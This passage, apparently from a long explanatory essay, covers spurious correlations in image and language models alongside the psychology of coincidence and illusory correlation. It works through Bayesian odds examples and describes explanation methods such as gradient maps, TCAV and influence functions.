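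A search through so many possible groups could find a negative relationship by chance, just as a search through 10,000 features finds a strong correlation. A group is therefore convincing only if the reversal also appears in models that weren't used to select it. Even then, the reversal might have some other cause, such as wrong labels. OODSelect is still useful evidence that a rising average doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts.

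### Larger models and broader training

Broad training can make models much less sensitive to a change of data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP and compared a large version of it with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 25.2 per cent and CLIP's to 60.2. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn that dataset's peculiarities.

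But web images contain correlations too. Waterbirds tend to appear on water in them, which would explain why the early version of CLIP did so badly on the worst group without training on the Waterbirds dataset. More varied data helps if it contains enough exceptions to the correlation. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained language models were more robust to spurious correlations because they learned more from the few exceptions in their training data. When exceptions were very scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

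A larger dataset can contain stronger spurious correlations. Stojnić and colleagues compared models trained on the usual 1,000 classes of ImageNet with models trained on the larger version, which has about 21,000 classes. Compression marks interfered more with object recognition in the models trained on the larger version. The correlation between compression and class was also slightly stronger in that version, at 0.067 compared with 0.047. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the stronger correlation may not fully explain the greater interference.

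There is little sign that size alone keeps a language model from relying on surface patterns. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on CLADDER questions. Before training, the models scored between 52 and 64 per cent. All of them scored above 80 per cent after 2,000 examples and above 94 per cent after 16,000, and they improved at about the same rate despite their difference in size. Clarke and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns, because they would expect larger models to learn causal reasoning faster.

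There is little evidence on the frontier models of 2026. Clarke and colleagues tested several on causal questions, but none of the image studies above included one. Janizek and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. The error rates of 56 to 65 per cent for absent objects come from a study of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do much better on the same images.

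## How do people recognise a coincidence?

A person looking through dataset D might notice that every husky stood on snow, but would be unlikely to conclude that snow makes a dog a husky. Psychologists have studied the related question of how people decide that a striking pattern is a coincidence. A coincidence here is a co-occurrence that looks patterned but that people attribute to chance.

In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) propose that a coincidence is an event that supports an alternative to the theory a person currently favours, but not strongly enough to overcome the alternative's low prior, which is how plausible the person found it before seeing the data. For example, on 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, a New York State lottery came up 9-1-1, which gives some support to the idea that someone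 arranged the draw. Improbability alone doesn't make a result a coincidence, since 7-2-3 had the same 1 in 1,000 probability, but it doesn't suggest any particular alternative and nobody would have noticed it.

The probability of a general kind of event, such as "all heads", doesn't fully explain how remarkable the event seems. Griffiths (2004) gives an example in his doctoral thesis, *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*. Exactly 15 heads in 23 tosses is slightly less likely than four heads in four tosses (5.84 per cent compared with 6.25 per cent), yet it seems much less remarkable.

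### Weighing evidence against a prior

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account uses Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₀ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₀)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₀)]

Here h₀ is the favoured theory, h₁ the alternative and d the data. The last term is the odds on the alternative before the person sees the data. The middle term, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the data are under the alternative than under the favoured theory. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the person sees the data.

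Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a jar of 999 fair coins and one trick coin that always lands heads, and flips it repeatedly. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. Heads is twice as likely with the trick coin as with a fair one, so each head doubles the odds that the person picked the trick coin.

| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio for the trick coin | Odds afterwards |
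|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 to 1 for a fair coin |
| 10 | 1,024 | about level |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1,050 to 1 for the trick coin |

Five heads in a row are a mere coincidence because they make a trick coin more likely but still improbable. Ten are suspicious, and twenty are good evidence of a trick coin. If the jar held equal numbers of fair and trick coins, five heads would put the odds at 32 to 1 in favour of a trick coin, and people would not call them a coincidence.

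### Psychic powers, birthdays and bombs

Griffiths tested this account on 101 Stanford students. Some read about people who claimed to have psychic powers and tried to influence 100 tosses of a fair coin. Others read about drugs intended to change the sex of unborn rats, with 100 baby rats for each drug. Both groups saw the same set of results, which ranged from 47 to 99 heads or males. For each result, some students said whether it was just a coincidence or compelling evidence, and the rest rated how likely it was that the person had psychic powers or that the drug worked.

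The students needed much stronger results to believe in psychic powers than to believe in the drugs. If a biased coin could have any bias with equal probability, the likelihood ratio for k heads in n tosses is

2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses from n. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio is about 427. Griffiths estimated from the students' answers that the median prior was 0.23 for a drug and 0.0004 for psychic powers. With these priors, 70 males give odds of about 130 to 1 that the drug works, but 70 heads leave odds of about 6 to 1 against psychic powers. The same formula explains the counterexample above. Four heads in four tosses give a ratio of 3.2 in favour of a biased coin, while 15 in 23 give 0.71, which slightly favours a fair one.

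Griffiths estimated the priors from the answers he was trying to explain, so a good fit to those answers is not very impressive. But the students who gave ratings had similar priors (0.20 for a drug and 0.0011 for psychic powers) to those who chose between "coincidence" and "evidence". The more convincing one group rated a result, the fewer people in the other group called it a coincidence (correlation −0.98).

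In another experiment, 93 students rated how big a coincidence it would be to meet a group of people with particular birthdays. They rated four people born on 3 August as a bigger coincidence than four born on the 17th of different months, and rated those as a bigger coincidence than four born on different days in January. If a host had invited only people born on one of m dates, each guest's birthday would have a probability of 1/m instead of 1/365, so the likelihood ratio for four guests would be (365/m)⁴. This is about 18 billion for a single date, 860,000 for the twelve 17ths and 19,000 for the 31 days of January.

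Griffiths' full model considered many such rules and allowed for guests who didn't follow them. It ranked the groups of birthdays much as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When he removed the effect of the number of dates, the correlation fell to 0.12. He also had to choose which rules to include and how plausible each one was. When he made them all equally plausible, the original correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Students thought longer lists of unrelated birthdays were bigger coincidences, but the model predicted the opposite. In a follow-up survey, 23 of 73 students said that such birthdays seemed suspiciously evenly spread through the year.

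A third experiment was based on many Londoners' mistaken belief during the war that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. After the war, R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The 537 bombs were distributed as one would expect if they had fallen at random. Griffiths told 235 students that the bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere, then asked them to rate patterns of dots on a map. Their ratings depended on the number of bombs, the share that fell in a cluster and how tight the cluster was. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the likelihood ratios.

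### Why people reject the snow rule

The coat rule and the snow rule fit dataset D equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and only the prior can favour one over the other. Someone who started with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the coat rule would still have the same odds after a million photographs from the same source.

A few exceptions would change the odds much faster. Suppose 1 per cent of labels are wrong. A photograph of a husky on grass would be labelled "husky" with a probability of 0.99 if the coat rule is right and 0.01 if the snow rule is right, so that label has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of the coat rule. Even someone who started at 999 to 1 in favour of the snow rule would favour it by only about 10 to 1 after seeing one such photograph labelled "husky", and would favour the coat rule by about 10 to 1 after two.

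People prefer the coat rule partly because of what they know about causes. A dog's genes affect both its breed and its coat, and standing on snow doesn't change its genes. Griffiths calls this kind of knowledge an intuitive theory and argues that it determines which causal relationships people consider plausible. Even young children have such expectations. In experiments from 1982 that he describes, they knew that a lamp was more likely than a fan to produce a spot of light, and that a fan was more likely than a tuning fork to blow out a candle.

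People also know what the labels are for. "Husky" names a breed, and a dog doesn't change breed when it goes indoors. If the same photographs were labelled "winter" and "summer", most people would prefer the snow rule. If the labels were just 1 and 0, which is roughly what a classifier gets, people would have much less reason to prefer either rule.

Finally, people have seen dogs outside the dataset. Anyone who has watched a husky walk from snow onto grass has seen an exception to the snow rule. In Bayesian terms, the odds after one set of observations become the prior odds for the next, so two remembered huskies on grass can count as much as two in the dataset. A model trained only on D lacks this prior knowledge, although developers can try to build some of it into the model's training.

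Someone can reject the snow rule without calling the pattern a coincidence. A sensible person would attribute the match between snow and huskies to how people took or collected the photographs, rather than to chance, and still think that snow has nothing to do with what makes a dog a husky.

### Other explanations of coincidence

Johansen and Osman (2015), in *Coincidences*, argue that people call something a coincidence after they look for a cause and fail to find one. People notice a surprising repetition that seems unlikely to be chance, look for something that could have produced it, and attribute it to chance if they find nothing more plausible. For example, someone who drops a plate and then hears a loud bang outside will probably call this a coincidence, unless they live on an artillery range, where bangs are common. If the bang came first, it might have startled them into dropping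 the plate, which would explain the timing without chance.

Johansen and Osman also describe a pair of identical twins who grew up apart and met again after 40 years. Both smoked the same brand of cigarettes, and both had married a woman named Linda and then a woman named Betty. They had also been in the audience of the same television show on the same night. Shared genes might explain some of the twins' tastes, but they hardly explain why both attended that show. A psychic link would explain more, but most people find it less plausible than chance.

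Defining a coincidence as whatever remains after a failed search for a cause is useful because people often find something coincidental without having any particular cause in mind. The Bayesian account can use "something connects these events" as the alternative hypothesis, but this is too vague to determine how probable the data should be, so the likelihood ratio is hard to calculate. However, under the failed-search definition, whether something counts as a coincidence depends on what the searcher knows. Someone who didn't know that hospitals mark their scans might attribute a correlation between a mark and an illness to chance.

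Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, collected real coincidences in a diary study and asked people how coincidental each one was. They concluded that the Bayesian odds only partly explain these judgements, and that a feeling of coincidence is a sign of a possible unknown cause. They warn that deciding too quickly can lead believers to accept a cause that doesn't exist and sceptics to dismiss a real one.

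Maguire and colleagues (2019) take another approach and explain surprise as the detection of a lack of randomness. Six rolls of a die are as likely to give 464255 as 666666, but the second result is much more surprising. One difference is that the second can be described briefly as "six sixes", while the first has no obvious description shorter than itself. This explains how people could notice a pattern before thinking of a cause. But it doesn't explain why they reject the snow rule, because "all the huskies are on snow" is as short and regular a description of D as "all the huskies are fluffy".

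### Infants and children

Griffiths argues that most coincidences mislead modern adults because adults already have fairly accurate theories of the world. People with less accurate theories have more to learn from coincidences. For example, Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart, and concluded that they were the same comet, which returned in 1758. Young children have even more to discover, so they should pay close attention to coincidences.

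Some evidence suggests that infants recognise coincidences. Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants' Early Understanding of Coincidences*, showed eight-month-olds a box that held six balls of different colours. An experimenter shook the box and let a ball fall out, apparently at random, four times, putting the ball back before each new draw. Each sequence of four colours had a probability of 1 in 1,296. Infants looked for an average of 13.7 seconds when all four balls were the same colour and 10.2 seconds when they were all different.

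When the experimenter took the balls from her pocket instead, infants looked longer at the different colours (16.0 seconds) than at the repeated colour (10.1 seconds), so they didn't simply prefer repeated colours. In a second experiment, 15 infants aged about 13 months played for an average of 25 seconds with a box that had produced four balls of one colour and 7 seconds with a box that had produced four colours, but the difference was only borderline significant. Sim and Xu admit that the infants may have thought that four yellow balls were less probable without considering whether the box was rigged.

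Cao and Feigenson (2022), in *Children's representations of coincidences*, asked whether the availability of an explanation and the number of matching events affect what people call a coincidence. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes their experiments in *Adults and children judge coincidences differently, study reveals*. Cao and Feigenson gave 117 adults short stories in which several events coincided, and some of the stories included a possible explanation. Adults were more likely to call the events a coincidence if there was no explanation. In those stories, they were also more likely to do so as more events matched, but less likely when every event matched, apparently because they suspected a cause. The coin example follows the same pattern, since five heads seem more of a coincidence than two, but twenty are evidence of a trick.

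In a simpler version for 94 children aged four to ten, even the youngest were more likely to see a coincidence when there was no explanation. But only those aged about seven and over responded to the number of matching events as adults did. The younger children may have understood less about how evidence accumulates, but the test used spoken questions, so their language skills may also have affected the results.

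### Do people misjudge chance?

Many psychologists and statisticians think coincidences impress people because people underestimate how likely they are to happen by chance. Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller argued in 1989 that many coincidences resemble the birthday problem. The number of people needed for an even chance that two of them share a birthday grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible birthdays. If a year had 100 times as many days, the group would need only about ten times as many people. A 1995 study that Griffiths cites found that people expect the two numbers to grow in proportion, which would mean 100 times as many people.

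People can also forget how many chances an event had to happen. Johansen and Osman describe someone who won two lotteries within a few months in 1985 and 1986. A newspaper put the odds at one in a trillion, but the more relevant figure was the chance that anyone, anywhere, would win twice after buying several tickets a week for years. The psychologist Ruma Falk suggested in the early 1980s that people judge a coincidence as an example of a general kind of event. If so, their surprise depends on how broadly they define that kind, and the newspaper defined it far too narrowly.

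Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried to reconcile intuition with probability theory in *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001). In their 2007 paper, they argue that people are good at judging how strongly a coincidence supports an alternative explanation, but reach irrational conclusions because they overestimate how plausible that explanation was to begin with. Someone who believes in psychic powers after 70 heads may have understood the evidence but started with too high a prior. Griffiths suggests that this tendency might be left over from childhood, when the world is full of causes we don't yet know about.

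The experiments with birthdays and bombs support only part of this reply. Students were good at ranking coincidences by strength, but they could have produced the same ranking while overestimating every likelihood ratio. Griffiths also rescaled the model's predictions to fit the ratings before comparing the two. The results therefore don't show that people know how strong the evidence is in absolute terms.

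Some mistakes about randomness would be hard for anyone to avoid, because a few tosses can give strong evidence that a coin is biased but only weak evidence that it is fair. According to the formula for an unknown bias, eight heads in eight tosses favour a biased coin by about 28 to 1. Four heads and four tails are the best possible evidence for a fair coin in eight tosses, but they favour it by only about 2.5 to 1, since a slightly biased coin could easily give the same result.

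Forgetting about a search can count as a mistake about either chance or the prior. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 yes/no features on 13 patients, and only one matches the diagnosis every time. An unrelated feature chosen in advance would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of doing this. Suppose also that, before the test, the developer thought there was an even chance that exactly one feature determined the diagnosis, and considered each feature equally likely to be the one. The prior odds that this feature determined the diagnosis, rather than none of them, were then 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 8,192 gives odds of about 0.8 to 1, so the match is roughly as likely to be chance as not. A developer who forgot the other 9,999 features and started with even odds on this one would end up with odds of 8,192 to 1 in its favour.

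## Which spurious correlations mislead people?

Both subtle and simple correlations can mislead people, although the husky example suggests that people discard simple coincidences, such as white pixels at the bottom of a photograph. A correlation can be subtle because people find it plausible, because they overlook how someone selected or pooled the cases, or because they cannot perceive the feature. Psychologists have studied plausibility, selection and pooling in experiments, and have also found that people make mistakes about correlations that are not subtle in any of these ways.

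### Plausible correlations

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a man, a woman and a self-portrait, and a psychologist infers personality traits and symptoms from the drawings. Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinicians which features of the drawings indicated which traits. According to *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), 91 per cent said unusual eyes tended to indicate suspiciousness, and 82 per cent said a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had failed to find these links.

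The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had assigned the statements at random, so the features of the drawings were unrelated to the symptoms. But the students reported the same links between features and symptoms as the clinicians had. In 1969 the Chapmans found the same thing with the Rorschach inkblot test. Clinicians and students both thought that certain answers indicated homosexuality, which was then an official psychiatric diagnosis, although the students' materials contained no such correlation.

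Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, in which people report a correlation between two things that are unrelated, less strongly related than they think, or related in the opposite direction. Relying on a spurious correlation is a different mistake because the correlation is present in the data, as it is between snow and huskies in dataset D. The students saw a link that their data did not contain.

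An experiment by Koslowski (1996), described in Waldmann and Hagmayer's *Estimating causal strength* (2001), is closer to the husky problem. People judged evidence about what helps hospital patients recover. They thought a causal link was more likely when faster recovery was correlated with longer visiting hours than with heavy drapes in the room, even though the correlation was the same. Either correlation could easily be spurious, since a wealthy hospital might have long visiting hours, heavy drapes and better doctors. But people are more likely to look for such an explanation when the correlation involves drapes.

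The Bayesian account of coincidences can explain why. A low prior protects people from the snow rule, but a high prior can preserve a false belief. Suppose a student thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that suspicious people tend to draw unusual eyes. If they do, the student expects 70 per cent of the drawings with unusual eyes to carry the statement about suspicion, compared with 50 per cent if there is no link. The student then sees 20 such drawings, and exactly ten carry the statement. The likelihood ratio in favour of the link is

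(0.7¹⁰ × 0.3¹⁰) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.17

The odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.6:1, so the student still thinks the link is probably real. The odds would be roughly even after about 26 drawings with unusual eyes, half of them with the statement.

The student has done nothing wrong so far, but the Chapmans asked about the drawings the students had just seen. A student who had counted accurately could have said that these drawings showed no link and still believed that other drawings would. The students' expectations seem to have affected what they noticed or remembered. This is a more serious problem than a high prior, because new data can't correct a belief if people misread the data to fit it.

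Strong fears can have a similar effect. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook (1989) showed slides of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers to women with either a strong or a weak fear of the animals. An electric shock, a tone or nothing followed each slide, and each outcome was equally common after every kind of slide. Women with a strong fear overestimated how often a shock followed the animal they feared, and they gave higher estimates than the less fearful women.

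Training doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing false correlations. Dowling and Graham (1976) paired scales from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, with unrelated descriptions of behaviour. Undergraduates reported false links for six of the ten behaviours, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine. The course may have given them more expectations to read into the data.

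Other researchers have found illusory correlations with different materials. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) randomly paired handwriting samples with invented personality profiles and showed them to people who knew nothing about graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. Watts and colleagues count this study among the replications of the Chapmans' work.

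### Correlations created by selection

If a picture editor throws away every photograph that shows neither a husky nor snow, huskies and snow become negatively correlated in the photographs that remain. Someone looking at those photographs has to think about the missing ones to explain the correlation. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people think about missing cases when they know how the visible ones were selected.

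Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

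In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70 each. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The 74 people in this condition gave an average estimate of 119. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, and their average estimate was 110. They could do the arithmetic when all six numbers were on the screen.

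Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, people who had to infer the missing numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Most of the people who answered consistently either made the full correction or ignored the missing numbers completely, so the difference didn't come from everyone making half of the correction.

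Participants who received feedback on six earlier tasks did no better. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see reduced the error by about half, so many people could apparently make the correction but hadn't thought of it. In another version, the computer randomly chose which numbers to show. The best guess for each missing number was then 100, but many participants still ignored the missing numbers. Their main mistake was therefore probably forgetting what they couldn't see, rather than misunderstanding selection specifically.

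These participants were estimating an average, but a correlation is probably harder to correct, because people must work out which combinations of feature and label are missing. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' outcomes. Developers who download a dataset often have less information than the people in Bonn, who knew the exact rule for which numbers would be missing.

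### Correlations created by pooling

Combining groups can also create a misleading correlation, even if no cases are missing. Waldmann and Hagmayer asked 36 students whether irradiation improves the quality of tropical fruit. The students received a list of 80 samples, which showed whether each one had been irradiated and whether its quality was good. Some of them learned that the samples came from two types of fruit:

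| | Type A | Type B | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated | 16 of 36 good (44%) | 0 of 4 good (0%) | 16 of 40 good (40%) |
| Not irradiated | 3 of 4 good (75%) | 5 of 36 good (14%) | 8 of 40 good (20%) |

Overall, irradiated fruit was twice as likely to be good, but within each type it was less likely to be good. Type A was much better than type B to begin with, and 36 of the 40 irradiated samples were type A. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

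Splitting the data isn't always right. Other students saw the same list but learned that the two groups were samples that researchers had randomly assigned to two investigators. The type of fruit can affect its quality, so a fair comparison has to be between fruit of the same type. But there is no reason to think the investigator affects the quality, so those students should have used the overall figures. Waldmann and Hagmayer found across three experiments that people's assumptions about causes changed how they judged identical data. The effort of processing the data also made a difference.

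People often fail to split data into subgroups when they should. *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference* (2003) reports experiments on *Simpson's paradox* in which women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each of two universities. In five experiments, participants generally assumed that women also did worse within each university, even when they were highly motivated. In three further experiments, the researchers made the universities more noticeable and gender less so, and added information about the order of events that clarified the universities' causal role. Participants could then solve the problem.

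In an experiment by Schaller and O'Brien (1992), one group solved fewer anagrams than another because its members had tried longer ones. Participants overlooked this unless the researchers told them to organise the results by length or gave them more time. In *How two causes are different from one*, Logan, Price and Spellman (2001) found that people were more likely to consider a second possible cause if someone had told them how it produced the effect, or if they had noticed that it occurred with the effect.

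An implausible result can make people look for a third factor. Researchers who followed 1,314 women in Whickham, in the north-east of England, for 20 years found that smokers lived longer than non-smokers. Few people would conclude that smoking is healthy, and the explanation was that the smokers were younger at the start. If the same data had suggested that vegetables were healthy, fewer people might have noticed the age difference. Pooling data from different groups can therefore mislead people more when the result is plausible, although the experiments on Simpson's paradox described here did not test this combination.

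### Signals nobody can perceive

Image models can learn to use compression marks and other camera traces. These are mostly invisible to people, so people usually can't reject them on sight. A simple calculation shows how a computer can detect a pattern far too faint for anyone to see.

Suppose one hospital's scanner adds a faint checkerboard to every image. It makes half of the pixels 0.1 levels brighter on average and the other half 0.1 levels darker, on a scale from 0 to 255. The image has a million pixels, and the brightness of each one also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 levels. No one could see the checkerboard. But a program can subtract the average of one half from the average of the other. Without the checkerboard, the result is about 0, with a standard deviation of

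10 × √(1/500,000 + 1/500,000) = 0.02

With it, the result is about 0.2, or ten standard deviations higher. If most of that hospital's patients are ill, this feature will predict illness. A person could look through thousands of scans without noticing it.

Subtle correlations mislead people almost by definition here, but in a weaker sense. People overestimate how well the model recognises the disease, but they don't come to believe that the checkerboard causes illness. They can also guard against such a signal without seeing it. If they know that the sick and healthy patients were scanned on different machines, they have a reason to distrust the correlation.

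### When simple correlations mislead

Hamilton and Gifford (1976) gave participants short descriptions of good and bad behaviour by members of two fictitious groups. According to Psychology Rocks' teaching handout *Year 12 Psychology* (2018), 18 of the larger group's 26 members did something good and 8 did something bad. In the smaller group of 13, 9 did something good and 4 did something bad. The proportion of good acts was the same in both groups, but participants judged the smaller group more negatively.

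Participants could easily see everything in this task. The groups were fictitious, so participants had no existing stereotypes that could have made the correlation plausible. Hamilton and Gifford proposed that rare things stand out. Members of the smaller group and bad acts were both rare, so people noticed the combination and gave it too much weight.

Another explanation is that participants hadn't seen enough examples. Suppose someone starts with no opinion and treats each group as if it had already done five good things and five bad ones. After the descriptions, they would estimate the share of good acts as

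(18 + 5) / (26 + 10) = 64 per cent for the larger group

(9 + 5) / (13 + 10) = 61 per cent for the smaller group

The estimate for the smaller group stays closer to the neutral starting point because there is less evidence about it. With ten times as many descriptions in the same proportions, the gap would shrink from three percentage points to less than one.

This explanation predicts that the effect will fade as people see more examples. Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues (2010), in *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear*, found that it did. But according to *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, another study from the same year found the effect persisted through even longer training. One difference was that Murphy and colleagues asked for ratings every few examples, while the other researchers asked only at the end. Perhaps frequent ratings made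 people pay more attention to the proportions.

The effect extends beyond negative opinions of small groups. In three experiments, Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) asked people to guess which of two groups performed each act. People associated the more common kind of act, good or bad, more strongly with the larger group, whether or not they received feedback. Both explanations predict this. If good acts are rare, they should be distinctive in the smaller group, and a lack of evidence should make people underestimate how badly that group behaves.

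People can also come to believe that a useless treatment works if most patients recover anyway, as Matute and colleagues found in studies of causal illusion. Suppose 32 of 40 patients who take a drug recover, and so do 8 of 10 who don't take it. The recovery rate is 80 per cent in both groups, so there is no sign that the drug works. But it is easy to mistake the 32 patients who took it and recovered for evidence that it does.

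Watts and colleagues explain that people tend to judge whether two events are related mainly by how often they occur together. People should also consider how often each event occurs without the other and how often neither occurs. Suppose 40 patients take a drug and 80 per cent of them recover, the same rate as among untreated patients. The 32 cases of treatment followed by recovery can make the drug look effective. If only 20 per cent had recovered in each group, there would be eight such cases, and the drug would look less impressive.

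Lack of evidence could also explain some of this. Someone who starts with five imaginary recoveries and five failures in each group would estimate a recovery rate of 74 per cent with the drug and 65 per cent without it. The estimates differ because there are fewer untreated patients. If the real rate were 20 per cent in both groups, the estimates would be 26 per cent with the drug and 35 per cent without it, and the drug would seem harmful. But these gaps should shrink as the number of patients grows, and *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* reports that causal illusions can last, so caution about small samples is probably not the whole explanation.

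Belief in the effects of the full moon may have a similar origin. In a 1985 survey, 49.4 per cent of college students thought the full moon was associated with strange events such as violent crimes and psychiatric admissions. A meta-analysis published the same year covered 37 studies and found no evidence that people behave more abnormally in any phase of the moon. A full moon is as easy to see as snow, but people may remember the nights when it coincided with something strange and forget the uneventful ones.

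Watts and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo found that people were less prone to these illusions if they understood when they were likely to have them. But simply warning people about a different bias, hindsight bias, has been largely ineffective.

### How people use backgrounds

People who consciously reject the snow rule may still use snow to recognise a dog. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reports experiments that Davenport and Potter published in 2004. They pasted objects into 28 photographs of settings where the objects either belonged or looked out of place, such as a zebra on the African plains or in a living room. Participants saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, then a scrambled image, and then typed the object's name.

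Participants named 82 per cent of the objects correctly when the background fitted and 68 per cent when it didn't. In a second experiment, participants named the background instead, and were right 70 per cent of the time when the object fitted and 54 per cent when it didn't. Only 12 people took part in each experiment, so these figures are imprecise, but both differences were statistically significant.

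People could have guessed the object from the background without seeing it. For example, someone who glimpsed a living room might have typed "sofa." This happened only once in the 168 trials with an object that didn't fit its background, and the researchers corrected for it. Many of the mistakes were blanks or vague answers. An image classifier that had learned a shortcut would be more likely to give the answer the background suggested.

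Hollingworth and Henderson argued in 1998 and 1999 that guessing explained earlier results of this kind. In those experiments, people saw the name of an object and then said whether it was in a picture. They were more likely to say yes if the object fitted the scene, even when it wasn't there. When Hollingworth and Henderson had people choose between two objects that both fitted the scene, or two that both didn't, the background made no difference. Davenport replies that their method may have favoured objects that didn't fit, because they always asked about those. They also used each scene several times, which may have weakened the effect.

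*Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reports a replication in which people again named objects more accurately on backgrounds that fitted. But *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* describes two online experiments with 300 participants in which a fitting background made people worse at detecting changes or distinguishing between objects, tasks that didn't involve naming them. One possible explanation is that an expected background helps people identify an object but also makes them pay less attention to its details.

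The effect of background on naming resembles a model's use of a spurious feature, but this doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes under normal conditions. With more than 80 milliseconds to look, almost anyone could recognise a zebra in a living room. Davenport also found that people named 91 per cent of objects correctly on a plain white background, more than on a fitting one, perhaps because the outline was clearer. People appear to use the background, often sensibly, when they can't see the object well.

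### Is simplicity what matters?

People can overlook the effects of selection and pooling, and they can't see some of the signals that models use. But a simple correlation can also mislead them if it seems plausible. The supposed link between unusual eyes and suspicion is as simple as the one between snow and huskies. People reject the link to snow because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it stands, but they have no equally good reason to reject the one between eyes and suspicion.

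It is therefore more accurate to say that people reject implausible correlations than that they reject simple ones, and Koslowski's comparison of visiting hours and drapes supports this fairly directly. But implausibility doesn't explain why participants judged Hamilton and Gifford's smaller group more harshly, since they had no reason to expect its members to behave worse. Their mistake came from how often different events occurred. The evidence also comes mostly from people who reported a correlation that wasn't in their data, and people might be better or worse at rejecting a real correlation that is irrelevant to the task.

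If plausibility matters more than simplicity, people should be much less reliable outside the subjects they know. Almost everyone knows enough about dogs to dismiss snow in a photo as irrelevant. Someone looking at microscope slides of an unfamiliar disease might see a blue tint on every positive slide and not know whether the disease or the laboratory's stain caused it.

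## Can people find a spurious correlation inside a trained model?

A person who knows that a laboratory's stain tinted the positive slides blue still can't tell from the slides whether a model uses the tint. The model is a long list of numbers, and nobody can read a rule about colour from it. Researchers have therefore developed methods, usually called explanations, that summarise what a trained model relies on. Finding the spurious feature matters because, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out, methods for correcting a shortcut typically assume that someone has already identified it.

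Most of the explanations that researchers have tested on people are maps of influential pixels, scores for named concepts, or lists of influential training examples.

### How the explanations work

A pixel map shades each pixel of a picture according to its influence on the prediction. The simplest maps use the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for a class changes as the pixel changes:

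|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here F(x) is the score that picture x gets for the class, and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. The same idea works for any feature. The max-margin classifier for dataset D had a weight of 0.19 on the coat and 0.96 on the background. Its gradients are these weights, so an explanation would show the background as about five times as influential as the coat.

Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. LIME hides parts of the picture, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers.

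Concept scores, such as those from a method called TCAV, start with a concept that the user chooses. To test for snow, the user collects some pictures with snow and some without. A program finds the direction v in the network's internal responses that best separates the two sets. It then calculates

∇F(h) · v

for each husky photograph, where h is the network's internal response to it. The result is positive if a shift towards "snow" would raise the score for "husky", and the concept score is the share of husky photographs for which this happens. A concept gets a score only if someone has thought of testing it.

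A list of influential training examples ranks the training pictures by their effect on one prediction. The program estimates how much the loss on a test picture t would change if training gave slightly more weight to a training picture i:

−∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's adjustable numbers and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the most influential pictures for a husky on snow all show snow, the user might suspect the snow rule. But every husky in D stands on snow, so a model that used the coat could produce much the same list.

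### Wolves on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

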